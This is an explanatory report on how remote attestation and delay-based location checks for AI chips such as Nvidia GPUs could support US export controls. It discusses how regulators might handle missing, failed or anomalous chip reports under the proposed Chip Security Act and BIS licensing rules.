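# Acting on Missing, Failed or Anomalous AI Chip Attestations

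## How a chip reports, and three ways a report can go wrong

An attestation is a cryptographically signed report that a chip makes about its own identity and state and sends to an outside party. Cloud customers already use attestation to check that a rented processor is genuine and correctly set up before they send it confidential data. Researchers now propose that governments use it to check whether the chips that train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), are still where their export terms allow them to be. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, in effect proposes the same thing.

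The demand for AI chips that report on themselves comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 such chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chip designers often sell to server makers, whose machines reach users through distributors and resellers. Each sale is an opportunity for diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers the controls, looks for diversion using trade data, intelligence, industry tips and overseas checks. Reports from the chips themselves would add a steadier source of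 information. But no regulator is publicly known to run such a scheme for AI chips, so there is no public record of one deciding what to do when a report is missing or wrong.

### From key to verdict

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, defines the usual terms. The signed claims in an attestation are called evidence. A verifier checks the evidence and issues a verdict, and a relying party acts on the verdict. Written rules, called the appraisal policy, govern how the verifier turns evidence into a verdict and how the relying party turns the verdict into an action.

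In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how Nvidia's H100 does this. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip, where only an internal security processor can read it. The chip uses that key to certify a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. A chain of five certificates links both keys to Nvidia and ends in a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself.

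The verifier sends the chip a challenge, a new and unpredictable number called a nonce, which the chip must include in what it signs. A recording of an earlier report would contain the wrong nonce, so a correct reply cannot be older than the challenge.

An H100 returns a signed list of 64 measurements. Each contains a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the underlying firmware or setting changes. The verifier first swaps the root certificate that came with the machine for its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It checks the signatures up the certificate chain, uses an online Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, and checks the signature on the report. Then it downloads the reference values, the known-good measurements Nvidia publishes for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the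 list. If any measurement doesn't match, the verifier reports that the GPU is not in an expected state. If they all match, the user can start using the GPU.

In this architecture, the relying party does not believe a device is compliant until it receives a good verdict. In the examples that Birkholz and colleagues give, the relying party loses little by waiting, because it can withhold something the device's owner wants. A healthcare system withholds patient records from a machine that cannot prove its condition, or a manufacturer withholds the key to a machine-learning model. An export agency is in a weaker position. The chip has already left the country and computes equally well without a good verdict, so unless someone has built a lock into it, the agency has nothing to withhold that the owner needs day to day.

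### Who checks and who acts

Under an export licence, the relying party is mainly BIS. The exporter is also a relying party if its licence requires it to act on a bad verdict, for example by halting further shipments. It is less settled who the verifier would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists three kinds of organisation that could carry out checks: BIS, the exporter, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet.

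Much of the infrastructure for checking chip reports is already running. Nvidia operates a cloud verifier that compares evidence from its GPUs with reference values and issues signed results for others to use, and Intel operates a separate one that can work alongside it. These services establish that a GPU is genuine and in a known state, but not that it belongs in a particular building. A chip company also has an interest in its customers' chips passing. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend that a third party with BIS certification run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. They also want a single body to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. Missing reports can be detected only by checking against a list of chips that should be reporting, so this record is essential.

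Choosing a verifier is harder under a treaty. The relying party would be the treaty body and, ultimately, its member states, and no state has much reason to accept verdicts from a rival's chip company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way around this, in which a secure processor that all sides trust is sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. An attempt to extract the key might cause the chip to destroy itself. The paper estimates that development would take perhaps one to two years, with another year for mass production and retrofitting.

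### Timing the reply

An ordinary attestation does not prove where the chip is. Delay-based (or ping-based) location verification does this by timing the chip's signed replies. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues for this method. A landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that returns in 10 milliseconds, five each way, came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". Detours through other networks only add delay, so they can make a chip harder to locate but cannot make it appear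 closer to where it should be. Using several landmarks narrows the area. In an implementation plan with the same title as the IAPS paper, each landmark takes about twenty measurements and keeps the fastest, and the plan cites research with a median error under 100 kilometres. The method works only when the chip has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip in a shipping container or a warehouse cannot answer a challenge, so even an honest owner's chip will not respond, and a diversion at that stage goes undetected.

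### Silent, invalid, unexpected

A silent chip is a registered chip whose report does not arrive when it is due. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If those chips had been registered and due to report, all of them would have been silent while they waited for approval. Chips in working data centres can fall silent too. Standard firewalls block the incoming pings, and a GPU usually needs an ordinary processor to relay its messages, so a fault in either one stops its reports. Some owners deliberately keep whole sites off the internet. For these sites, the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points to periodic on-site audits. Reports can also fail to arrive because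 the verifier is down.

When a report is missing because of wrongdoing, it can be very hard to tell remotely from an innocent absence. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. In the alleged scheme, which Avellar and Grunewald summarise, the real servers had gone to China and inspectors saw non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. A replica has no key, so it cannot sign a report. A remote verifier that challenged those serial numbers would have received no response, just as it would from a rack of genuine spares with the power off.

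An invalid report arrives but fails a check of its signature, certificate or freshness. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the list of results that its verification tools return, has separate entries for whether the signature is good, whether the certificate is valid, expired or revoked, and whether the nonce matches. If a report has a good signature over an out-of-date challenge, the owner may have recorded it while the chip was in the approved building and be replaying it now that the chip is somewhere else, or the network may have been slow. Some schemes send all parties the same number and change it periodically, instead of challenging each chip separately. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a verifier in such a scheme can discard good evidence as stale if it does not allow for the time messages take to travel.

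A report shows an unexpected configuration when it is valid but its contents differ from what the owner declared or the agency approved. The signature is good and the nonce is fresh, but a measurement doesn't match its reference value, or the chip's debugging functions are on when they should be off. A location estimate that contradicts the registered address also counts.

A measurement mismatch can have an innocent cause. Nvidia introduced a repair for certain GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, that permanently switches off faulty memory channels so that the customer need not send the chip back. The repair changed the chip's physical measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the change as legitimate. Nvidia warned in an advisory that repaired chips might fail attestation with a measurement mismatch, although nothing was wrong with their security. An owner could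 also cause a mismatch by altering the chip's firmware, perhaps to weaken its reporting. Nvidia advised customers to install a newer driver and, until then, to show the advisory to their security team. A dishonest owner could show the advisory too, so the driver update is the better test. After the update, a repaired chip should pass, and a chip that still fails needs some other explanation.

### False alarms and missed detections

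Because the same observation can have an innocent cause or result from a violation, any appraisal policy will make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a compliant chip or site that the verifier flags as suspect. A missed detection is a violation that the verifier doesn't flag, which can happen even when every report is in order. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. A copy of the key could then be used to answer challenges from the approved address while the chip worked elsewhere.

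Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, as the conversion of delay into distance shows. Landmark servers measure the delays between one another over known distances and fit a curve that gives the greatest likely distance for each delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes setting the curve so that about 95% of the measured points fall below it. In the other 5%, the true distance is greater than the curve's maximum, so an honest chip with such a reading may appear to be on the wrong side of a border. Raising the curve to include 99% of the points would remove most of those errors, but it would also enlarge the area in which every chip might be. A chip that had crossed a nearby border would then more often go uninvestigated, because its reading would still be consistent with a location in the approved country.

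Better evidence can reduce both mistakes at once. The plan would compare readings over hours or days and flag a chip only when a suspicious pattern persists, which filters out temporary congestion. It would not filter out a lasting change in how a data centre connects to the internet, which IAPS lists among the innocent reasons a chip may seem to have moved. A chip that isn't reporting provides no readings to compare, so the only evidence is how long it has been silent.

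The relying party therefore has to decide how to treat missing reports. If it lets months of silence pass, disconnection becomes the easiest way to hide a diverted chip, because a smuggler can unplug a cable instead of stealing a key or replaying recorded replies. Stronger checks on the reports that do arrive make this worse, because they make faking a report harder but sending none stays just as easy. If the relying party treats every silence as a violation, it punishes owners whose chips are silent because of warehouse storage, a misconfigured firewall or a cut line. The number of owners wrongly punished depends on how often chips held by compliant owners fail to report.

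The penalty matters as much as the threshold. IAPS treats chips that have stopped reporting as suspicious, and describes locks that would disable a chip, or slow it down until the owner explains, when nobody can verify its location. Under such a rule, an accidental outage at the verifier could stop a data centre that has done nothing wrong. The implementation plan would delay such locks until thorough testing has shown that the system is accurate and secure. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise describes flags as leads for BIS to investigate. A false alarm would then do much less harm, but BIS would still have to decide how many days without a report justify sending an inspector.

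## Technical standards: how a verifier grades a report

Published attestation standards cover who writes the rules for judging a report and how finely a verifier can grade one. None sets a number of days after which a missing report should count against an owner. Engineers wrote the standards for deciding whether to give a computer access to something, so some of their rules fit an export agency badly.

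### Two sets of rules

The architecture of Birkholz and colleagues divides the appraisal policy in two. The verifier's owner writes the policy for evidence, which can require that a measurement equal a reference value, fall within a range, belong to an approved set or agree with another claim. The relying party's owner writes the policy for acting on results. Under an export licence, a chip company or an accredited auditor could write the policy for evidence, because it knows which firmware is genuine. BIS would have to write the policy for results, because it knows what the chip's owner promised and can impose a penalty.

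Each author also decides how old a claim may be. A report with the correct nonce can still contain measurements older than the challenge. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device that stores values at startup and signs them only when challenged. Such a report is good evidence of how the device started but weaker evidence of what has happened to it since.

A verdict can reach the relying party by two routes. In the "passport model", the verifier gives the verdict to the device, which presents it to the relying party. In the "background-check model", the relying party receives the evidence, forwards it to the verifier and gets the verdict back. A bank can use either model, because it can refuse access to a device that presents nothing. The passport model has a serious flaw for BIS, because an owner whose chip failed could withhold the verdict, and BIS could not tell this apart from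 an outage at the verifier. Under the background-check model, the verifier would return the failing verdict directly to BIS.

When no evidence arrives, the relying party continues to distrust the device, and Birkholz and colleagues leave almost every other decision to it. They mention that it can reduce the device's access, take it out of service or flag it for repair, but they do not suggest how long to wait or how often to try again. Their only example of missing evidence itself triggering an action is a watchdog timer that restarts a machine when it stops receiving fresh verdicts. The restart prevents malware from blocking updates indefinitely, and it does little harm if the verdicts stopped for a harmless reason.

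They also recommend care over the confidentiality of appraisal policies, since an attacker can learn from them where the defences are. But a company that faces penalties needs to know the rules. Because there are two policies, BIS could publish its deadlines and penalties while the verifier kept some of its tests for tampering private.

### Four tiers and a gap for silence

The simplest verdict is a pass or a fail. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes that the verifier instead score up to eight aspects of a device, including its individual identity, hardware, configuration and running software. Each score is a whole number from −128 to 127 and belongs to one of four tiers. Most of the negative numbers are set aside for reasons that a verifier's developer has added to the standard list.

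| Tier | Meaning | Examples of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | The verifier vouches for this aspect | 2: genuine hardware, or an approved configuration |
| Warning | The verifier has a reservation | 32: genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities; 36: security settings that the verifier cannot see |
| Contraindicated | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy | 97: a device or hardware that the verifier should recognise but doesn't; 99: failed cryptographic check |
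| None | The verifier makes no claim | 0: too little evidence; 1: elements it cannot evaluate; −1: the verifier itself malfunctioned |

If several codes fit one aspect, the verifier must choose one from the worst tier that applies. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a message format for these scores, in which the overall status can be no better than the worst score. The message can also include the original evidence and the identifiers of the policies the verifier applied, so that an auditor can reconstruct the decision. An owner appealing against a penalty would need both the evidence and the policy identifiers.

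These tiers distinguish cases that a pass-or-fail verdict would treat alike. Code 32 means the chip is genuine but has a known weakness, code 97 means the verifier cannot identify the chip, and code −1 means the verifier malfunctioned, for which the owner should not be blamed.

The scheme is less suited to missing reports. Voit and colleagues give a sample procedure for machines with a separate security chip, in which a timer can start an appraisal. If there is too little fresh signed evidence, the verifier issues a result with no scores. They describe an empty result as valid, but their formal data definition requires at least one score. They also tell the relying party to treat code 0 the same as no score. These details hardly matter for access control, because the device stays locked out either way, but BIS would need its own log of when each challenge was sent and what came back.

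The verifier normally marks a bad signature with code 99, which is contraindicated. But Voit and colleagues also describe a scheme in which the relying party makes a second check, and a bad signature or missing nonce in that check produces an empty result. An agency that investigated only contraindicated results would miss a forgery caught in the second check. None of the eight aspects covers location, so someone would have to define another score for it.

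The scores are labels for kinds of problem, and a higher number does not mean a higher probability of cheating. Voit and colleagues treat how a verifier reaches a score as out of scope. None of these specifications gives an error rate, such as the share of honest machines that would receive code 99 in a year. BIS could learn from a score what the verifier found, but it would need data from working machines to estimate how likely it is that the owner broke a rule. The draft is also unfinished. Its May 2026 version was due to expire on 19 November 2026, and its security considerations section contained only placeholder text.

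### Genuine but out of date

Processor makers already use intermediate verdicts. When a vulnerability or other update requires changes, Intel defines a new security level for its processors, and its verifier applies that level immediately. Cloud companies take longer to patch all their machines, so a machine can pass one day and be "OutOfDate" the next without having changed. Intel's *Platform TCB*, a guide to writing policies for these cases, describes a status other than "UpToDate" as relatively common after a security update.

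Two of the statuses apply to fully patched machines. "ConfigurationNeeded" means that a hardware setting leaves a vulnerability open, and "SWHardeningNeeded" means that the customer's own software has to change. Intel's listed causes of ConfigurationNeeded include ordinary features such as integrated graphics and hyper-threading, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions. In a post on Intel's support forum, *TCB Status always quotes ConfigurationNeeded on i5-8400*, a user whose processor has no hyper-threading describes following Intel's guidance on graphics and still getting the same status. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates that a lasting flag can have an ordinary cause.

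Intel's sample policy allows for slow patching with a grace period. It accepts a machine if its status is on an approved list, or if less than seven months have passed since the date of its security level. According to a comment in the same code, however, both conditions must hold. An out-of-date machine three months into the period would pass under the code but fail under the comment. If a legal penalty depended on the policy, owners and the agency could end up in court over which rule applies.

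Whoever writes the policy decides how serious "OutOfDate" is. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia propose a joint format for reports on a processor and its GPUs in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). In their sample result, the Intel platform is "OutOfDate" and has two security advisories against it, but its overall status is still "affirming". The sample also lists GPU components that have no reference value separately from those that contradict one. The GPU's fuses and some of its firmware are listed as having no reference value, nothing is listed as contradicting one, and the GPU's status is also "affirming".

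The proposal releases a customer's keys only if every component is trustworthy. That makes sense for a hospital's records, which could leak through any weak component. Under an export licence for GPUs, a GPU would fail the same rule if the processor beside it were unpatched.

Updates also cause trouble when a machine is newer than the verifier's list. Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021), in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*, point out that a verifier comparing fingerprints cannot distinguish a legitimate update from tampering. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues note in *PRA-TLS* (2026) that experiments with the open-source monitor Keylime produced such false alarms. Ozga and colleagues built an intermediary that signs the files in each update, so that a verifier can accept a file it has never seen. The intermediary handled 99.76% of the packages in the main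 and community collections of Alpine Linux. Nvidia has an easier task because it writes its own firmware and signs the reference values, but it still has to get new values to verifiers before owners install the update.

### What can fail in a GPU report

Nvidia's verifier returns one overall result and a list of separate findings. Besides the signature, certificate and nonce, Nvidia lists findings on whether:

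- the firmware identifier in the chip's certificate matches the one in the report;
- the verifier could fetch the reference values and confirm Nvidia's signature on them;
- the measurements match those values;
- secure boot, which allows only signed software to start, is on;
- the chip's debugging functions are off.

Version 2.0 of the list combined five tests of the certificate chain into a single true-or-false result, so a relying party could not tell an expired certificate from a revoked one. Version 3.0 gives the expiry date and the reason for any revocation. It also attaches a warning if Nvidia has only put a certificate on hold.

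An agency would have to distinguish outages from other errors when Nvidia's cloud verifier returns an error code and an empty set of findings. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists codes in the 5000s for problems with the service itself, such as 5001 when it cannot reach the revocation service and 5008 when it cannot download reference values. However, 5002 means that Nvidia has revoked a certificate. An agency might mistake this code for another outage because web codes in the 500s conventionally mean that the server is at fault.

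Faults can also look different after passing between services. Intel warns that when Nvidia's verifier is slow or down, Intel's service issues no verdict for the GPU, and the nonce may expire during a long delay. A log further down the chain could then record the owner's reply as late. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) proposes that one security component in a server sign a single report covering the devices attached to it. If that component broke, every GPU in the server would stop reporting at once, and BIS should count that as one fault.

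### From a failed check to a first response

Nvidia's guide gives a cause and a remedy for many of these failures, but it is written for customers who want the chip to pass. If measurements still don't match with supported software and the chip in its normal production mode, Nvidia advises the customer to stop using the system and find a replacement. That would be the wrong first step for an export agency, because the chip it most needed to examine would be removed from the site. BIS would want the owner to keep the chip registered and at its address until someone had explained the mismatch.

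The table below adapts Nvidia's causes and remedies to an export licence. The violator's potential gains and most of the responses are inferences, because no standard or agency has published such a list.

| Failed check | Likely innocent causes | What a violator could gain | Is a retry informative? | Proportionate first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report arrives | Power or network fault, firewall, storage, verifier outage | Time to move or hide the chip | Yes, if spaced over hours or days | Check the verifier's logs and neighbouring chips, contact the owner, start the grace period |
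| Verifier cannot get reference values or revocation status | Outage at Nvidia, blocked connection | Delay, if the owner controls the connection | Yes, once the service is back | Log it as a verifier fault and appraise the stored report again |
| Signature on the report | Corrupted data, software bug | Acceptance of an altered report, if nobody checked | Yes: random corruption should not recur | Send a new challenge; if it fails again, involve Nvidia |
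| Nonce | Driver fault, delay at the verifier | Replay of a report recorded before the chip moved | Yes: a recording will fail every new challenge | Send several new challenges and time the replies |
| Certificate chain incomplete, invalid or expired | Missing file, driver bug, lapsed certificate | Passing off another device as the registered chip | Only after a repair or renewal | Ask the owner to reinstall the software, then compare the chip's identity with the register |
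| Certificate revoked or on hold | Flaw that Nvidia found, unconnected with the owner | Use of a leaked key to answer for a chip elsewhere | No | Ask Nvidia for the reason; if a key leaked, seek other proof of location |
| Firmware measurements | Unsupported version, recent repair, developer mode | Altered firmware that weakens reporting | Only after an update and restart | Set a date for the update and appraise again |
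| Debugging on or secure boot off | Engineer forgot to restore settings after a test | A way into the chip's protected functions | Only after a restart with the right settings | Ask for an explanation and a restart in production mode |
| Genuine firmware, but out of date | Ordinary delay in patching | A known flaw that stays open | Only after an update | Allow a grace period, shorter if the flaw affects reporting |

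A retry is worth making when innocent and guilty causes would produce different results the second time. Corrupted data should arrive intact on a retry, while a replayed recording will fail again. Altered firmware and a legitimate but unlisted version will both produce the same mismatch on every retry, so the agency learns nothing until the owner changes something. Even a successful retry doesn't establish where the chip is, so the verifier should time the reply.

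### A worked case

Suppose a GPU in a registered data centre returns a report with a good signature, a valid certificate chain and the right nonce. But the GPU has firmware that is two versions old and is running in a mode its owner never declared.

The checks that passed rule out a replica or a recording, and nothing so far suggests diversion. Unless someone has extracted the key, the registered chip is on and responding, and a timed reply can test whether it is near its address.

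The age of the firmware matters less than what the missed updates fixed. An old version can still match its own reference values. The verifier could reasonably return "affirming" if the updates fixed only minor faults, but code 32, in the warning tier, fits better if they closed a security hole. Nvidia may also have revoked the certificate behind the old version's reference values, in which case it tells users to switch to a version it has not revoked.

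The undeclared mode is a matter for BIS's own policy, because Nvidia's verifier has no copy of the owner's declaration. If the GPU is in another production mode, every technical check may pass. Kostal and colleagues include a field for the purpose of a GPU's report, such as a particular confidential-computing mode, which BIS could compare with the register. A developer mode with debugging on would be more worrying. On Intel's processors, for example, debug mode lets the host machine read a customer's protected memory. BIS could reasonably treat a report showing developer mode as contraindicated until the owner restarts the chip in production mode.

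If the undeclared mode is an ordinary production mode, BIS might grade both it and the old firmware as warnings. Taking the worst score, as Fossati and colleagues do, would then make the overall result a warning too, the same as for either anomaly alone. Whether the two together should count for more depends on how they are connected. An engineer who restored a server from an old system image might have brought back both the old firmware and the old mode in one mistake. But if the missed update fixed a vulnerability that an owner can exploit only in the undeclared mode, an attack would require both anomalies. BIS could ask Nvidia whether the update fixed such a vulnerability before sending anyone to the site.

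The first response would then be a letter asking why the mode changed, setting a date for the update and requiring a new report after a restart. The deadline should be days away if the old firmware has a flaw that lets an owner falsify reports. Otherwise, something closer to Intel's seven months would do. An inspection becomes reasonable if the owner misses the date or the next report shows the same firmware and mode. Even a clean report describes the chip only when it was measured, and the owner could reinstall the old firmware the next day. An unannounced challenge a few weeks later would take little effort and give BIS a chance to catch that.

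## What laws, licences and treaty proposals require when a chip goes silent

BIS could enforce a deadline for a missing report only if a rule or licence condition made reporting compulsory. US law has no such general rule for AI chips yet, though the proposed Chip Security Act comes closest. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, someone would eventually have to notify BIS solely because a chip had gone silent. A later House amendment made that notification optional, and no version specifies a number of days.

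### From "credible information" to "fail to confirm"

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A U.S. House of Representatives working draft from that July, *Chip Security Act* (2025), shows the original wording and proposed changes. The bill would require a company with an export licence to report promptly to BIS if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was outside its licensed location, or that someone had diverted it to another user or tampered with it. Attempts to disable or spoof the location check would count as tampering.

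Silence alone probably would not have met this test, because a missing report does not show where the chip is. The exporter would have needed further information, such as a matching serial number on a Chinese resale site or signs that the owner had deliberately disabled the reporting software. An exporter that asked no questions was less likely to obtain such information.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a different text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the new reporting clause in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Under the clause, the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, would have to require a report whenever security mechanisms "fail to confirm" that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination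 of concern.

Because of the double negative, a silent chip can trigger a report even if nobody suspects the owner. If the only mechanism is a ping and the chip doesn't answer, the mechanism has confirmed nothing, so a report is due once the people responsible have had a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. A reply with a bad signature would probably have the same effect, since it confirms nothing either.

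However, the new test is narrower for a chip that responds from the wrong place. Suppose a chip licensed for a data centre in Malaysia sends timed replies that place it in Thailand. Under the 2025 wording, the exporter would have credible information that the chip had left its licensed location. Under the 2026 wording, this clause might not require a report, because the mechanism may have confirmed that the chip is not in China. The move could still breach the licence. Outdated firmware would not trigger the clause either, unless it prevented the location check or there was evidence of tampering.

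In June 2026 Huizenga offered a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It keeps the "fail to confirm" test but changes the final rule from one that "includes" the reporting duty, as in the committee's version, to one that "may include" it. Commerce could therefore comply with the amendment without requiring anyone to report a silent chip.

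| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring security mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, with a study due after 210 days |
| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, wrong user or tampering | Failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern | Same as March |
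| Must Commerce impose the duty? | Yes, within 180 days | Yes, within one year | No |
| Who reports | The holder of the licence or other authorisation | The reporting clause names nobody | Left to the regulations |
| How soon | "Promptly" | After a reasonable time to verify or repair | Same as March |

### An audit can replace a ping

All of these texts regulate "chip security mechanisms", a broader category than signed reports from chips. Huizenga's amendment lists periodic on-site audits, periodic statements from a company that Commerce considers reliable, and pings through a landmark server. The bill calls the company statements "attestations", but in them the company states that its chips are accounted for, and no chip has to sign them. Commerce may require different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

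The definition of a lapse therefore depends on whether Commerce chooses pings or audits for a site. With pings, a lapse is a chip's failure to respond, while with audits, chips don't send reports, so a lapse is a missed audit or a count that finds too few chips. If audits happen every six months, a smuggler who removes a chip the day after one could have nearly half a year before anyone notices. Rehman objects that an owner who knows the schedule can also move incriminating items off-site before an inspection, and wants random inspections as well as scheduled ones.

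Silence matters even less when a company only has to state that it still has its chips. An American cloud company could switch off a thousand GPUs in its own data centre abroad and still truthfully certify that it had all of them. This is sensible for a company with good control of its buildings, because it would avoid an investigation every time an engineer took a rack out of service.

The choice of mechanisms also gives honest owners a way to end a silence without reconnecting the chips. The reporting clause refers to mechanisms in the plural, and an audit is one of them. If chips are in storage and can't be confirmed by ping, an auditor might be able to confirm them by counting them and checking that they are genuine. Commerce would have to say whether one mechanism can make up for the failure of another.

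### What the final rule would have to settle

The most obvious gap in the June amendment is that it gives no range for the "reasonable time", so Commerce could choose anything from an hour to several months.

It is also unclear who would have to report. A chip designer that runs the landmark servers would notice the silence first, but the data centre's operator knows whether the power is off. The amendment tells Commerce to seek public comment on who has the duty to report and how companies should share information securely and submit notifications. Unless the rule makes one company responsible, each could assume that another has told BIS.

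The clause covers a failure to confirm the status of "any" covered product, which can be a chip or a computer that contains chips. Read literally, the clause could turn a power cut in a hall with 10,000 separately registered GPUs into 10,000 reportable failures. Commerce could let the operator file one notice for the whole hall, but it would still need the serial numbers, because otherwise an owner could hide a few missing chips among thousands that had merely lost power.

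The amendment would also allow Commerce to keep a register of the location and current user of every covered product, and to demand the necessary information from companies, but wouldn't require either. Without a register, BIS could not tell which chips had gone silent. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use it.

Once a report reaches BIS, the amendment lets Commerce verify the chip's ownership and location in any manner it considers appropriate, but it doesn't require an investigation or give BIS a deadline. Breaking the new rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows civil fines of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. These penalties concern the duty to report, so a company that reported a silent chip on time would have met this duty even if nobody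 ever found the chip.

The owner would not lose any computing power either, because the amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions. BIS would have to rely on measures such as fines, inspections and refusing future licences.

Companies might find it hard to overturn Commerce's choices in court, because the amendment applies a section of the 2018 law that exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of federal agencies. This makes the public consultation before the final rule more important, as it may be data-centre operators' best chance to explain how often their equipment loses its connection.

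If the President signed the amendment's text into law at the end of December 2026, Commerce's study would be due in late July 2027, its proposed regulations in late September and its final rule at the end of that year. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. These are maximum periods, and Rehman urges Americans to press Commerce to move faster. Commerce could also waive any of the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened US competitiveness.

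### The defence bill

Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that senators would include the Act in a package of amendments to their version of the bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the final package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

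The U.S. House of Representatives' text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, reports that the bill would cap shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. Both chambers still had to pass the bill. Faisal describes the tracking measure as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits either the March or the June wording. For silent chips, it matters whether the enacted law says the final rule "includes" a reporting duty or only "may include" one.

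### Nvidia's own requirement

Before Congress acted, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

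Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. AsiaOne reported about six times as many H200s in storage in Hong Kong alone. The new requirement will increase coverage only among neoclouds, and it is unclear whether a front company that claimed to be buying servers for its own research would count as one.

The announcement sets no reporting interval, grace period or penalty for the requirement. Nvidia could presumably refuse further sales to a neocloud whose chips stopped reporting, or withdraw technical support, but it has not committed to either. Nvidia also promises to keep checking products at customers' sites after shipment, but does not say that a lapse in reporting would prompt a visit.

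If results reach BIS through customers who collect them and present them at an audit, the arrangement resembles the passport model, in which the owner of a failing chip can withhold the result.

### When ignoring silence becomes knowledge

BIS can attach conditions to an export licence without new legislation or Nvidia's voluntary cooperation, and breaking a condition violates the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. A condition could require a named company to report any chip that had been silent for a stated number of days. Even without such a condition, a seller that ignores a chip's silence takes a legal risk because of how the regulations define knowledge.

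Under that definition, a company knows of a violation if it is aware of a "high probability" of one. BIS can infer such awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. The regulations forbid, among other things, selling, transferring, financing or servicing an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur.

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the regulations, a seller can generally rely on what its customer tells it unless there is a "red flag", a circumstance suggesting that an export may be going to an improper user, use or destination. The seller then has to inquire. If it cannot resolve the concern, it should refrain from the transaction or take the matter to BIS and wait. The guidance's list of red flags includes a customer who declines routine installation, training or maintenance.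 The list is illustrative, so BIS could treat a customer's silent chips as a red flag without amending the list.

The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind", which means cutting off information that would normally reach them. A company would be self-blinding if it told its staff not to open the list of silent chips. Under the guidance, a policy of avoiding bad news gives no protection from liability and would usually count against the company.

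Suppose a server maker has sold 1,000 GPUs to a cloud company in Malaysia. In March, 400 of them stop reporting. In April, the customer orders 1,000 more. If the customer explains that a cooling system failed, supplies the repair records and brings the 400 chips back online, the seller has good grounds to proceed. If the customer refuses to explain and the seller ships anyway, BIS could argue that the seller consciously disregarded a high probability of diversion. The seller could reply that outages of this size are common. The success of that defence would depend on how often they happen at honest sites and what else the seller knew about the customer.

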